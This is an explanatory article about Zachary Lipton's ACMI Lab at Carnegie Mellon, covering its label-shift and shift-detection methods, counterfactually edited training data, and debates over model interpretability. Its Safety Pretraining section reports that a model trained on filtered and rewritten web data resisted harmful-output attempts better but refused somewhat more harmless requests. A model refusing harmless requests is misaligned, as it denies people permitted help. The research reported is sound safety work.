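# Zachary Lipton's ACMI Lab at Carnegie Mellon: robustness research and critiques of machine learning practice

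## The lab, its director and the problem it starts from

The Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence (ACMI) Lab at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh studies machine learning, the part of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Zachary Lipton, an associate professor at the university, runs the lab. Its *Research Topics* page lists six areas: causality, deep learning, fairness and accountability, healthcare, natural language processing, and robustness. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, appears in most of the group's papers but is rarely their main subject. The group writes on its *deep learning* page that it cares less about tweaking the design of networks than about how networks change more fundamental problems.

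Lipton gave two meanings for the lab's name in an interview with Karen Thomas, *Reliable deep learning in dynamic environments* (2023). The first comes from statistics. An estimate of a coin's chance of heads gets closer to the truth with more tosses but is never exact. The second is that the task a model is trained on can be only a rough approximation of the job it is needed for. For example, researchers train a model to make predictions when they want help with a decision, or they train it on data from one place and hope it will work in another. Lipton described the lab's work as looking for gaps of this kind.

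Some of the lab's papers are attempts to close a gap. In an early one, Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola introduced Black Box Shift Estimation (2018), a method for handling changes in how common each class is. Researchers still cite it, most recently in *INCONVENIENT* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models generalize from samples collected because they were easy to get. Other papers are complaints about a gap that the field would rather overlook. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Lipton asked what researchers mean when they call a model interpretable. He and Jacob Steinhardt criticized the field's writing habits in "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" (2019), part of the *Research for Practice* series.

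### Lipton's career and the people in the lab

Lipton earned a bachelor's degree in economics and mathematics at Columbia University in 2007 and spent several years as a jazz saxophonist before turning to machine learning. He then earned a master's degree (2015) and a doctorate in computer science (2017) at the University of California, San Diego, according to his Carnegie Mellon University faculty profile, *Zachary Chase Lipton*. Charles Elkan and Julian McAuley supervised his doctorate.

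The thesis dealt with data that unfold over time, and much of the work around it used hospital records. Lipton wrote "Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks" (2016) with David Kale, Elkan and Randall Wetzel, according to ML Anthology's catalogue of papers, *Lipton, Zachary Chase*. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier steps, which suits a patient's chart, where readings arrive hour by hour. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps.

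Patient charts also have missing values. A second paper from 2016, written with Kale and Wetzel and listed in ML Anthology's *Lipton, Zachary C*, used recurrent networks to model them directly. Doctors order the tests they think a patient needs, so the absence of a test can be a clue to the patient's condition. But which tests doctors order depends on the hospital as much as on the disease, so a model that relies on missing values at one hospital could go wrong at the next. The lab's later work on robustness is largely about failures of this type.

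Early in his career, Lipton was a research scientist at Amazon AI and, according to Natarajan in *Your AI versus my AI*, helped create MXNet, Amazon's software framework for deep learning. He also spent time at Microsoft Research in Redmond and Bangalore. By April 2017 he was on his way to Carnegie Mellon, where he became an assistant professor of machine learning and operations research. He now has tenure there and holds the Raj Reddy chair.

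In early 2023 the lab had about a dozen doctoral students and several master's students. The bibliography *Zachary C. Lipton* lists at least 191 of his papers from 2014 to 2025, and students led many of them. Saurabh Garg studied what happens to a model when its data change, including how to predict its accuracy on new, unlabeled data. Divyansh Kaushik and Danish Pruthi worked on language. Kaushik studied the texts that models learn from and how people could edit them so that models learn the right patterns, while Pruthi's "Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations" (2020) is part of the lab's criticism of explanation methods. Kundan Krishna worked on summarization and on detecting factual errors in text written by language models. Pratyush Maini studies the data used to train large language models: what the models memorize, how to filter the data before training, and how to make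 a trained model forget something. Maini's papers, including "Safety Pretraining" (2025), make up a good part of the lab's recent output.

Not everyone involved in the ACMI Lab's work comes from computer science. The lab's older news items record a grant to Lipton and the philosopher David Danks for experiments, led by the postdoctoral researcher Sina Fazelpour, on how people and computers make decisions together. They also mention Jonathon Byrd's work on the survival of patients waiting for a liver transplant, and a fellowship for Leqi Liu, who studied how to fit automated systems to human preferences.

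Lipton's medical work extends to Abridge, a company founded in 2018 whose software turns recorded conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. He advised the company for years, and Abridge (2023) announced him as its first Chief Scientific Officer in February of that year. He later became Chief Technology Officer as well. Abridge (2026) named San Oo, formerly of Notion and Slack, as Chief Technology Officer on May 21 of that year, and Healthcare Dive reported that Lipton had moved to a science advisory role after receiving tenure. Some biographies, including those from the ACMI Lab and in Carnegie Mellon University's *Zachary Lipton*, still give his old title.

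The job is relevant to Lipton's severe criticism of medical AI because he was for three years a senior executive of a company that sells it. It does not seem to have softened his criticism. In the interview with Thomas, which appeared three days after the Abridge announcement, he called some of the methods offered for making medical models trustworthy "quackery".

### The blog and the textbook

Lipton founded the blog Approximately Correct while still a doctoral student. Its most widely read argument appeared in the spring of 2017, in the post *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*. Lipton wrote that a great many people knew something important was happening in machine learning but few had any concrete sense of what it was, so the demand for stories far exceeded the supply of people able to tell them accurately. Most academics lacked the interest or the talent to write for the public, most journalists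 lacked the technical background, and opportunists filled the gap. He promised further posts on self-appointed "influencers", futurists and the press. He was concerned about political harm, because voters and legislators who don't understand what the technology does cannot regulate it sensibly, and they worry about sentient machines while overlooking discrimination by algorithms already in use.

The post's evidence is thin by the standards Lipton would soon ask of other researchers. It consists of the traffic to his own articles (those on deep learning drew about ten times as many readers as other data science stories), some published lists of influencers that included few AI researchers, and the questions educated people asked when he told them his job. InfoQ's *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* (2017) relayed his argument to software developers but objected that good courses and papers were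 free to anyone who wanted to learn. Lipton made the same case at a technology conference the next year, saying it was getting harder to tell a real advance from "snake oil". MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is often overhyped—and here’s why that’s dangerous* (2018) reported his worry that people would place too much faith in algorithms for driving and clinical diagnosis.

In the interview with Natarajan, Lipton made the same complaint about his own profession. A researcher who builds a system to answer questions about a passage of text can call the task "reading comprehension", which suggests that the machine understands what it reads, though no experiment has shown that it does. Lipton also gave recognizing a rainbow-colored dog as an example of reasoning that machines could not do, and current models do it easily. But his point about names would hold however capable machines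 became, because it concerns what a paper has demonstrated.

Lipton also responded to public ignorance by teaching. He co-wrote *Dive into Deep Learning*, a free textbook written entirely in Jupyter notebooks, which mix text with code the reader can run and change. The lab says the book has reached millions of readers.

### Why a high test score can mean little

An invented example illustrates the problem the lab starts from. A hospital wants software that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia. The software is a classifier, a function that takes an input $x$ (here an X-ray) and returns a label $y$ from a fixed list (here "pneumonia" or "healthy"). To build it, developers collect several thousand X-rays that radiologists have labeled and split them at random into training data and test data. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the radiologists'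 labels on the training data. The developers use the test data only after training, to measure the share of X-rays the classifier gets right, which is its test score.

Suppose the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test X-rays correctly, an accuracy of 90%. Because the split was random, the test X-rays come from the same distribution as the training X-rays. A distribution, written $p(x, y)$, gives the probability of every combination of image and label. The test therefore works like Lipton's coin. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000}$, or about one percentage point, so the classifier's true accuracy is very probably between 88% and 92%. A larger test set would narrow this range.

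That precision applies only to more X-rays from the same distribution. Lipton told Thomas that claims of superhuman performance on medical tasks typically rest on tests of this sort, and that the assumption behind them is often violated in practice, sometimes disastrously. A new hospital may adopt the model, or conditions may change where it is already in use. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model learned from (the source data) and the data it is used on (the target data).

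Shifts come in many forms, and two of them have simple definitions. One can split the distribution in either of two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

In label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ does not. Pneumonia becomes more or less common, but X-rays of pneumonia and of healthy lungs look as they did before. In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. The hospital sees a different mix of X-rays, but a given X-ray is as likely to mean pneumonia as before.

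Label shift can make most of the 90% classifier's alarms false. Suppose half of the 1,000 test patients had pneumonia, and the classifier caught 475 of those 500 and wrongly flagged 75 of the 500 healthy ones. Of its 550 alarms, 86% were right. A clinic that screens the general public then starts using it, and only 2% of patients there have pneumonia. Among 1,000 of them, at the same error rates, it catches 19 of the 20 sick patients and wrongly flags 147 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 19 of its 166 alarms are right, or about one in nine. Its accuracy falls to 85%, while a program that answered "healthy" every time would score 98%.

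Covariate shift lowers accuracy in a different way. Suppose instead that 900 of the test patients were adults and 100 were children, and that the classifier, having trained on few children, made 54 mistakes on the adults and 46 on the children. The total is again 100 mistakes and a score of 90%, an average that hides the classifier's weakness on children. At a children's hospital the same software would be right 54% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin.

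The right prediction for the same image depends on which kind of shift has happened. Suppose a faint shadow appears four times as often in patients with pneumonia as in healthy ones. Where half of the patients are sick, Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) puts the chance of pneumonia given that shadow at 80%. If the new clinic differs by label shift, with 2% of patients sick, the chance drops to about 7.5%. Under covariate shift, it by definition stays at 80%.

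Unlabeled X-rays from the new clinic may show that faint shadows have become rarer, but they cannot show why on their own. Fewer sick patients would have this effect, and a different mix of patients might too. Finding the cause requires knowledge from outside the data, about how the disease spreads or how the clinic selects its patients. This is why Lipton told Thomas that without further assumptions "we are simply out of luck", and that with clear ones there is hope.

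A classifier can also learn a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. Suppose the first hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, and the machine stamps a small mark in the corner of each picture. The mark is then correlated with pneumonia, so a training algorithm that only rewards correct labels is likely to use it. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, healthy patients' X-rays have the mark too, and the classifier wrongly flags them as pneumonia. This change is not label shift, because healthy X-rays now look different. It is also not covariate shift in cases where the lungs alone leave room for doubt, because the mark used to be real evidence of pneumonia in those cases and no longer is. The developers could not have found the fault by testing on ten times as many X-rays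 from the first hospital, because the mark would have been correlated with pneumonia in those as well.

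## Distribution shift and misleading correlations

### Estimating how common each class has become

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients are sick. In January it flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably not 5%, because some flagged patients are healthy and some sick patients go unflagged. Black Box Shift Estimation estimates the true rate using the classifier's known error rates.

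Write $\hat{y}$ for the classifier's output, $p$ for the source distribution and $q$ for the target distribution. The output depends only on the X-ray, and under label shift the X-rays of each class look as they did before. The classifier therefore flags the same share of sick patients as before, and the same share of healthy ones, so $q(\hat{y} \mid y) = p(\hat{y} \mid y)$. Summing over the classes gives

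$$q(\hat{y}) = \sum_y p(\hat{y} \mid y)\,q(y) = \sum_y p(\hat{y}, y)\,w(y), \qquad w(y) = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The only unknown is the importance weight $w(y)$, which is the frequency of class $y$ in the target data divided by its frequency in the source data. Developers get $p(\hat{y}, y)$ by running the classifier on held-out labeled source data and counting how often each output occurs with each label, which gives the confusion matrix $C$. They get $q(\hat{y})$, written as the vector $\mu$, by counting how often each output occurs on unlabeled target data. Then $\mu = Cw$, and inverting $C$ gives $w = C^{-1}\mu$.

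Suppose 10% of the patients in the training data are sick, and the classifier flags 80% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. In January it flags 35% of all patients. If $q$ is the new share of sick patients, then

$$0.35 = 0.8q + 0.05(1 - q)$$

and $q = 0.30/0.75 = 40\%$. The weight is $0.4/0.1 = 4$ for sick patients and $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$ for healthy ones. In matrix form, with flagged patients in the top row and sick patients in the left column of $C$, the same calculation is

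$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.35 \\ 0.65 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.08 & 0.045 \\ 0.02 & 0.855 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0.67 \end{pmatrix}$$

Developers can use the weights to retrain the classifier, counting each sick patient four times and each healthy one 0.67 times. Or they can correct its probabilities directly. If the classifier gave an X-ray even odds of pneumonia, the corrected odds are 4 to 0.67, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%.

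The method rests on three assumptions:

1. The change is a label shift.
2. Every class in the target data also appears in the training data.
3. The confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, this only requires that the classifier flag sick patients at a different rate from healthy ones.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or unbiased, but a bad one gives noisy estimates. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate of $q$ by 1.3 points. If the classifier flagged 30% of the sick and 25% of the healthy, the same error would move the estimate by 20 points.

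Developers can check the third assumption before deployment. The first is the dangerous one because it can fail unnoticed. Suppose 40% of January's patients are sick, but with a new strain that the classifier catches only 50% of the time. It now flags $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 23\%$ of patients. The calculation still uses the old detection rate of 80%, so it estimates that 24% of patients are sick. The flagged rate can't reveal the mistake, because it would also be 23% if 24% of patients had the old strain. Lipton and colleagues suggested reweighting the source X-rays by the estimated weights and testing whether they then resemble the target X-rays.

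After submitting the paper, Lipton and his colleagues learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966. Their paper added error guarantees and evidence that the method works on images.

Reducing each prediction to yes or no loses information. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) analyzed an alternative method that uses the classifier's full probabilities and picks the weights that make the target data most likely. Its squared error could be 2 to 10 times lower, provided the probabilities were calibrated (for example, 70% of the patients given a 70% chance of pneumonia have it). Newer work such as *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) still describes both methods as background.

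### Detecting a shift and predicting its cost

People have to notice a shift before they can correct for it, but machine learning systems tend to fail without warning. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods for detecting shift. They used two standard image collections, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs, and altered the test sets in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing images of one class. They ran each detector on between 10 and 10,000 test images. Most of the detectors reduced each image to a few numbers, then tested statistically whether those numbers came from the same distribution as those from the original data.

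The best detector tested the probabilities that an ordinary classifier gives to each class, one class at a time. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000, compared with 21% and 67% for a network trained specifically to tell source images from target images. It is also convenient, because anyone who has deployed a classifier already has the model it needs. Although the theory behind this detector covers only label shift, label shift was among the hardest kinds for it to detect. When the researchers removed images of one class, it detected the change 7% of the time from 200 images, compared with 77% for large rotations and similar distortions.

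A shift in the data can set off an alarm without reducing accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that even MNIST's original training and test sets differ, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this difference does not harm a classifier. A hospital that gets an alarm would want to know how many predictions are now wrong, preferably without paying radiologists to label new X-rays.

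*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed Average Thresholded Confidence, a simple way to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabeled target data. Neural networks attach a confidence to each prediction but are often overconfident, so their average confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. The method uses labeled source data to find a confidence threshold where the share of predictions above it equals the share that are correct. It then estimates accuracy on the target data as the share of predictions above that same threshold.

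For example, suppose a classifier gets 8 of 10 source X-rays right, and its confidences on the ten are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.72 and 0.58. With a threshold of 0.75, eight confidences are above it, which matches the number of correct answers. (The two below it need not be the two wrong ones, because only the count matters.) On ten unlabeled X-rays from another hospital, the confidences are 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.55. Five of them are above 0.75, so the predicted accuracy is 50%. Averaging the confidences would have given 77.5%.

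On new photographs of the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, the best version of the method was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, while rival methods were off by about 6. The test data also included ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of the same objects, which Lipton helped create in 2019. The method was off by 7 to 18 points when familiar classes contained unfamiliar members, such as dog breeds absent from the training data, though the rivals did even worse.

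Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every shift. Even if we know the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target data only if this knowledge, combined with an assumption about the shift, leaves one possible $p(y \mid x)$ for that data. If two remain possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each. The available data are identical in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate for both and is wrong in at least one. The faint shadow described earlier is an example. A classifier that calls every shadow pneumonia would be right far more often under covariate shift than under label shift, but the unlabeled X-rays can be the same under both.

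Average Thresholded Confidence also depends on an assumption, even though its users never have to state one. In a toy problem with one reliable feature and one spurious one, the researchers showed that the method tracks accuracy correctly as the spurious correlation weakens, but it can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature also becomes less clear-cut. Firmer guarantees are possible when there is no shift. For its RATT bound (2021), the lab mixes randomly labeled examples into the training data and derives an upper limit on a model's error from how badly the model fits those examples.

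### When label shift is only approximate

Few real changes are pure label shifts. Garg, Erickson and colleagues pointed out in *RLSbench* (2023) that during the COVID-19 epidemic the share of positive patients changed, but so did treatments, the ages of the infected and the virus. They tested 13 methods of domain adaptation, most of which adjust a model using unlabeled target data as well as labeled source data. They used 560 pairs of source and target data, drawn from 14 datasets that included satellite photographs, tumor images from several hospitals and records of hospital readmissions. The examples within each class differed naturally between source and target, and the researchers resampled the data to change the class frequencies as well.

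Most of the adaptation methods helped when class frequencies stayed about the same, but when the frequencies changed severely, all but one of the popular methods tended to do worse than a model trained only on source data. So a hospital could make its software less accurate by adapting it to its own patients.

Two simple corrections often recovered 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. The first balances the classes during training, using the true labels for the source data and the model's current guesses for the target data. The second estimates the target class frequencies with a label shift method and reweights the finished classifier's outputs. When the frequencies had not changed, the corrections changed accuracy by less than half a point. The label shift estimates were useful even though their main assumption was false. No method was best in every case, and on text a plain source-trained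 model with reweighted outputs worked best.

Researchers often use target labels to decide when to stop training, which makes a method look better than it would in real use, where those labels are unavailable. Garg and colleagues also found that the choice of stopping rule changed results by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. Their benchmark does not cover target data with a class that was missing from training. The lab has studied that problem separately as learning from positive and unlabeled data, where the labeled examples all come from known classes and the unlabeled ones may include a new class.

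### Editing the training data

Accurately estimating a classifier's accuracy does not stop it from relying on a mark in the corner of an X-ray. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried to break spurious correlations in the training data. They paid online workers 65 cents per rewrite to make negative movie reviews positive and positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. One review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8.

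Counterfactually augmented data combine original texts with versions edited to have the opposite label. Simple classifiers trained on the original movie reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. After editing, every horror review is paired with a version that has the opposite label. Words that appear in both versions, such as "sports movie", cannot help a classifier tell a good review from a bad one.

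The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the five models that Kaushik and colleagues tested. One is a linear classifier that uses only how often each word occurs. The other is BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text.

| Training reviews | Linear, on originals | Linear, on edited | BERT, on originals | BERT, on edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
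| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,414 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than chance on edited ones. BERT's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because the spurious patterns did not hold in its pretraining text. Adding edited reviews to the training data helped both models on edited reviews, as expected, since the test edits came from the same pool of workers. Reviews from other websites are a better test. On Yelp reviews, the linear classifier scored 87.6% when trained on the combined data and 81.8% when trained on the same number of original reviews. On Amazon reviews, the corresponding scores for BERT were 85.1% and 80.0%.

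*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) offers a theory of why this works. In its model, a causal feature $x_1$ (the opinion in a review) determines the label, and a second feature $x_2$ (the genre) is correlated with $x_1$ only because the two share a cause. A linear regression that measures $x_1$ perfectly gives $x_2$ a weight of zero. If the measurement is noisy, some of the weight shifts to $x_2$, because $x_2$ carries information about $x_1$ that the noisy measurement misses. With every coefficient and variance in the model set to 1, the noise lowers the weight on $x_1$ from 1 to 0.6 and raises the weight on $x_2$ from 0 to 0.2. Editing works like an intervention on $x_1$ that leaves $x_2$ unchanged, which breaks the correlation between $x_2$ and the label.

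The theory predicts that replacing the words that carry the opinion with random ones should hurt a model badly on other websites, while scrambling the rest of the text should do less damage there, or even help. For a linear classifier of reviews, the first change lowered accuracy on Yelp by about 29 points and the second raised it by 1.5. The pattern was weaker for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There, scrambling the less relevant words lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.5 points on other datasets, compared with 6.2 points on the original one. The researchers called their analysis speculative, which seems fair given how much simpler a two-variable regression is than a movie review.

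Other groups soon had trouble reproducing the benefits. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the lab's 8,300 original and edited examples for language inference. On text from other sources, the model did no better than when trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. The edited data was less varied, with only about 70% as many distinct short phrases. When the researchers added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to the test sentences, the model did worse than one trained on just the 1,700 unedited originals.

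Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a likely reason. Suppose an editor makes "two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on many such pairs learns to check the verb, and may miss a change from two children to three. If editors never change a real clue, the training algorithm cannot distinguish it from a spurious one. In their experiments, a model trained on edits that inserted words classified 55% of edits involving negation correctly, compared with 69% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

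These two groups studied language inference and question answering, so their results did not disprove the gains on reviews. They did show that small edits do not solve the problem in general, and later researchers tried to make the edits more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger, freer changes, and in some settings the results outperformed the hand-edited reviews. Researchers also kept using the lab's own edited texts. *PairCFR* (2024), for instance, tested a new training method on them.

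### Safety in the pretraining data

The lab's recent work changes training data on a far larger scale. Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, from huge amounts of web text, and developers usually teach them to refuse harmful requests only afterward. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argued that this comes too late, because harmful patterns are very hard to remove once a model has learned them. They rated web texts for harm on a scale from 0 to 5 and made several changes before pretraining:

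- A language model rewrote harmful texts to add context. The caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The rewritten texts came to about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).
- The texts with the worst ratings, 4 and 5, became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. A language model then turned these dialogues into educational articles about ethics.
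- The researchers inserted a special tag into harmful passages that remained. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can steer it away from continuations in which the tag is likely to come next.

These measures cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model did no worse on standard language benchmarks, though it refused somewhat more harmless requests. It had 1.7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2025, so the figures may not hold for the largest models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has since reported that adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI to pretraining data also improves a model's behavior. This improvement was in addition to that from later safety training, and general abilities were only marginally affected.

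## What interpretability means and whether explanations can be trusted

A hospital that suspects its X-ray classifier of relying on a mark in the corner of the image might ask how the classifier reaches its answers. People usually call this asking for interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, first presented at a workshop in 2016, Lipton argued that researchers were calling their models interpretable without defining the word, and that they used it to mean several different things. He and Steinhardt later called such terms suitcase words.

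### Why people ask for it

A test score needs only a model's predictions and the correct labels. If people have the score and still ask for an interpretation, Lipton reasoned, they must care about something the score misses. He found five such aims in the literature:

- Trust can mean confidence that the model will be accurate, but it can also mean being comfortable handing over control. In that case it matters which examples the model gets wrong. If it fails only where people would fail too, supervising it gains nothing.
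- Causality matters to researchers who hope a model's patterns will suggest causes that they can then test by experiment.
- Transferability means that the model keeps working under distribution shift, including shifts that its own use brings about. Borrowers can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, for instance.
- Informativeness means telling people more than the bare prediction. A student who asks an advisor where to send a paper learns little from the name of one conference.
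- Fair and ethical decisions are hard to check by accuracy alone. A model that predicts which prisoners will reoffend could be accurate and still discriminate by race.

One of Lipton's examples, from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, shows how these aims can conflict. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They did die less often, presumably because doctors treated them more aggressively. For illustration, suppose that 10% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma, because they go straight to intensive care. Without it, 20% of the asthma patients would die. A model that predicts 5% for them is accurate on the hospital's records, and a researcher who notices the pattern may learn that intensive care saves lives. But asthma does not cause survival, and if the hospital uses the model to decide who can wait, asthma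 patients lose the treatment that kept their death rate low.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton sorted the proposed solutions into two families. Transparency means understanding how the model works, and it comes in three forms.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The term can apply to the whole model or to a single prediction. A balanced decision tree with a million endpoints is far too big to grasp, but making one prediction with it takes only 20 yes-or-no questions.

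A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The weights of a linear model can change with the choice of inputs, even though they seem to meet this standard. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model arrives at a single solution. Lipton wrote that nobody could prove this for deep networks or guarantee in advance that their training would work on a new problem.

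Post-hoc explanations give information about a prediction after it is made, but don't necessarily show how the model made it. A second model can write a justification in words. Researchers can also visualize what a network has learned. For example, Google engineers altered images to activate parts of a network more strongly, and dog faces appeared. A local explanation describes the model's behavior near one input. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels where a change would most affect the output, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. The system can also show similar cases, such as earlier tumors that the model represents in much the same way.

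People often give post-hoc explanations of their own decisions, though human brains have none of the three forms of transparency. In the later magazine version, Lipton added that researchers discussed what explanations should look like, or asked people which ones they preferred, but had no rigorous standard for whether an explanation was correct.

Other researchers quickly took up the two families. For example, Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019) used them to organize *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, a survey that went well beyond machine learning.

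### Rudin's case for simple models

The paper's best-known conclusion is that linear models are not always more interpretable than neural networks. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and one with heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable. In Lipton's own work on hospital records, linear models came close to a recurrent network's accuracy only with hand-engineered inputs, while the network could use readings a doctor would recognize.

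In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defends models that are interpretable by design. She favors sparse models, which use few inputs, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A linear model with thousands of inputs would fail her standard too, so she does not really contradict Lipton on this point.

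They differ more over whether transparency reduces accuracy. Lipton warned that using transparent models to win doctors' trust could hinder improvements in health care if those models were less accurate. Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 items of information, yet it is no more accurate than three if-then rules based on age and the number of past crimes. Requiring so many items also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the items, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the questionnaires contain at least one error.

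Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results let the team find and fix problems in the data, which helped more than any choice of algorithm. This is a problem for Lipton's premise, because the team wanted interpretability for the sake of accuracy itself.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age. For images, she claimed only that developers could build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, acknowledge that there is no known design for a large language model that is interpretable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is part of an effort to find one. Lipton said only that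 transparency may reduce accuracy in some cases, and that still seems right. But anyone who builds a risk score from a table should try a simple model first.

Lipton warned that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy people may end up with ones that are plausible but misleading. Rudin went further, writing that such explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well can misdescribe the model. For example, if a model uses age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, the explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could fit its predictions even though the model never uses race.

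Rudin's argument applies to explanations that are meant to stand in for the whole model. A partial explanation can be true even if it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. For example, it may correctly state that a classifier ignores the corner of every X-ray.

### Whether the word needs a definition

Lipton asked researchers who claim interpretability to name the notion they mean and to show that their method achieves it. Most have not done so. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining models, all from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined any goal for their explanations. (On a sample of 25 answers, the language model agreed with the researchers 88% of the time.)

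Some people doubt that a general definition would help. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability roughly as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms. But what is understandable depends on the human and the purpose, and Rudin thinks no all-purpose definition is possible because the notion differs from field to field. *Against Interpretability* (2020), a philosophy paper, argues that interpretability is usually a means to some other end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that people should discuss that end directly because treating interpretability as the problem hides solutions that involve no interpretation.

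This view is closer to Lipton's than it seems, because he asked only that each claim of interpretability define the term, not that all claims share one definition. The remaining disagreement is about whether the word "interpretability" is still useful once someone has stated the goal. It probably is for the asthma model, because nobody would have thought to test for a mistaken rule about asthma without first seeing that the model had learned one.

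### What doctors want

The title of Lipton's *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) comes from a common argument for interpretable models, that doctors will refuse a neural network's diagnosis if it comes without an explanation. Lipton thought discomfort with such diagnoses was reasonable but a poor basis for a research field, since few researchers had asked doctors what they would accept. He also criticized skeptics who say that people can't explain their decisions either. He replied that every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper, and that the skeptics also ask other people for explanations.

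In *What is Interpretable?* (2018), doctors rated linear approximations of a neural network as the least useful kind of evidence about it, although computer scientists had expected these to raise doctors' confidence about as much as decision trees would. *What Clinicians Want* (2019) surveyed clinicians from intensive care and emergency departments. According to the survey article *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021), they wanted explanations mainly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. An explanation could serve that purpose without accurately describing the model, which is a reason to be careful about building whatever doctors say they want.

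Lipton later co-wrote *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) with 19 others. The article, which hardly concerns explanations, argues that developers of medical AI should work backward from the goal of improving patients' health. That requires estimating what happens when doctors act on a model's output, which a test score does not measure.

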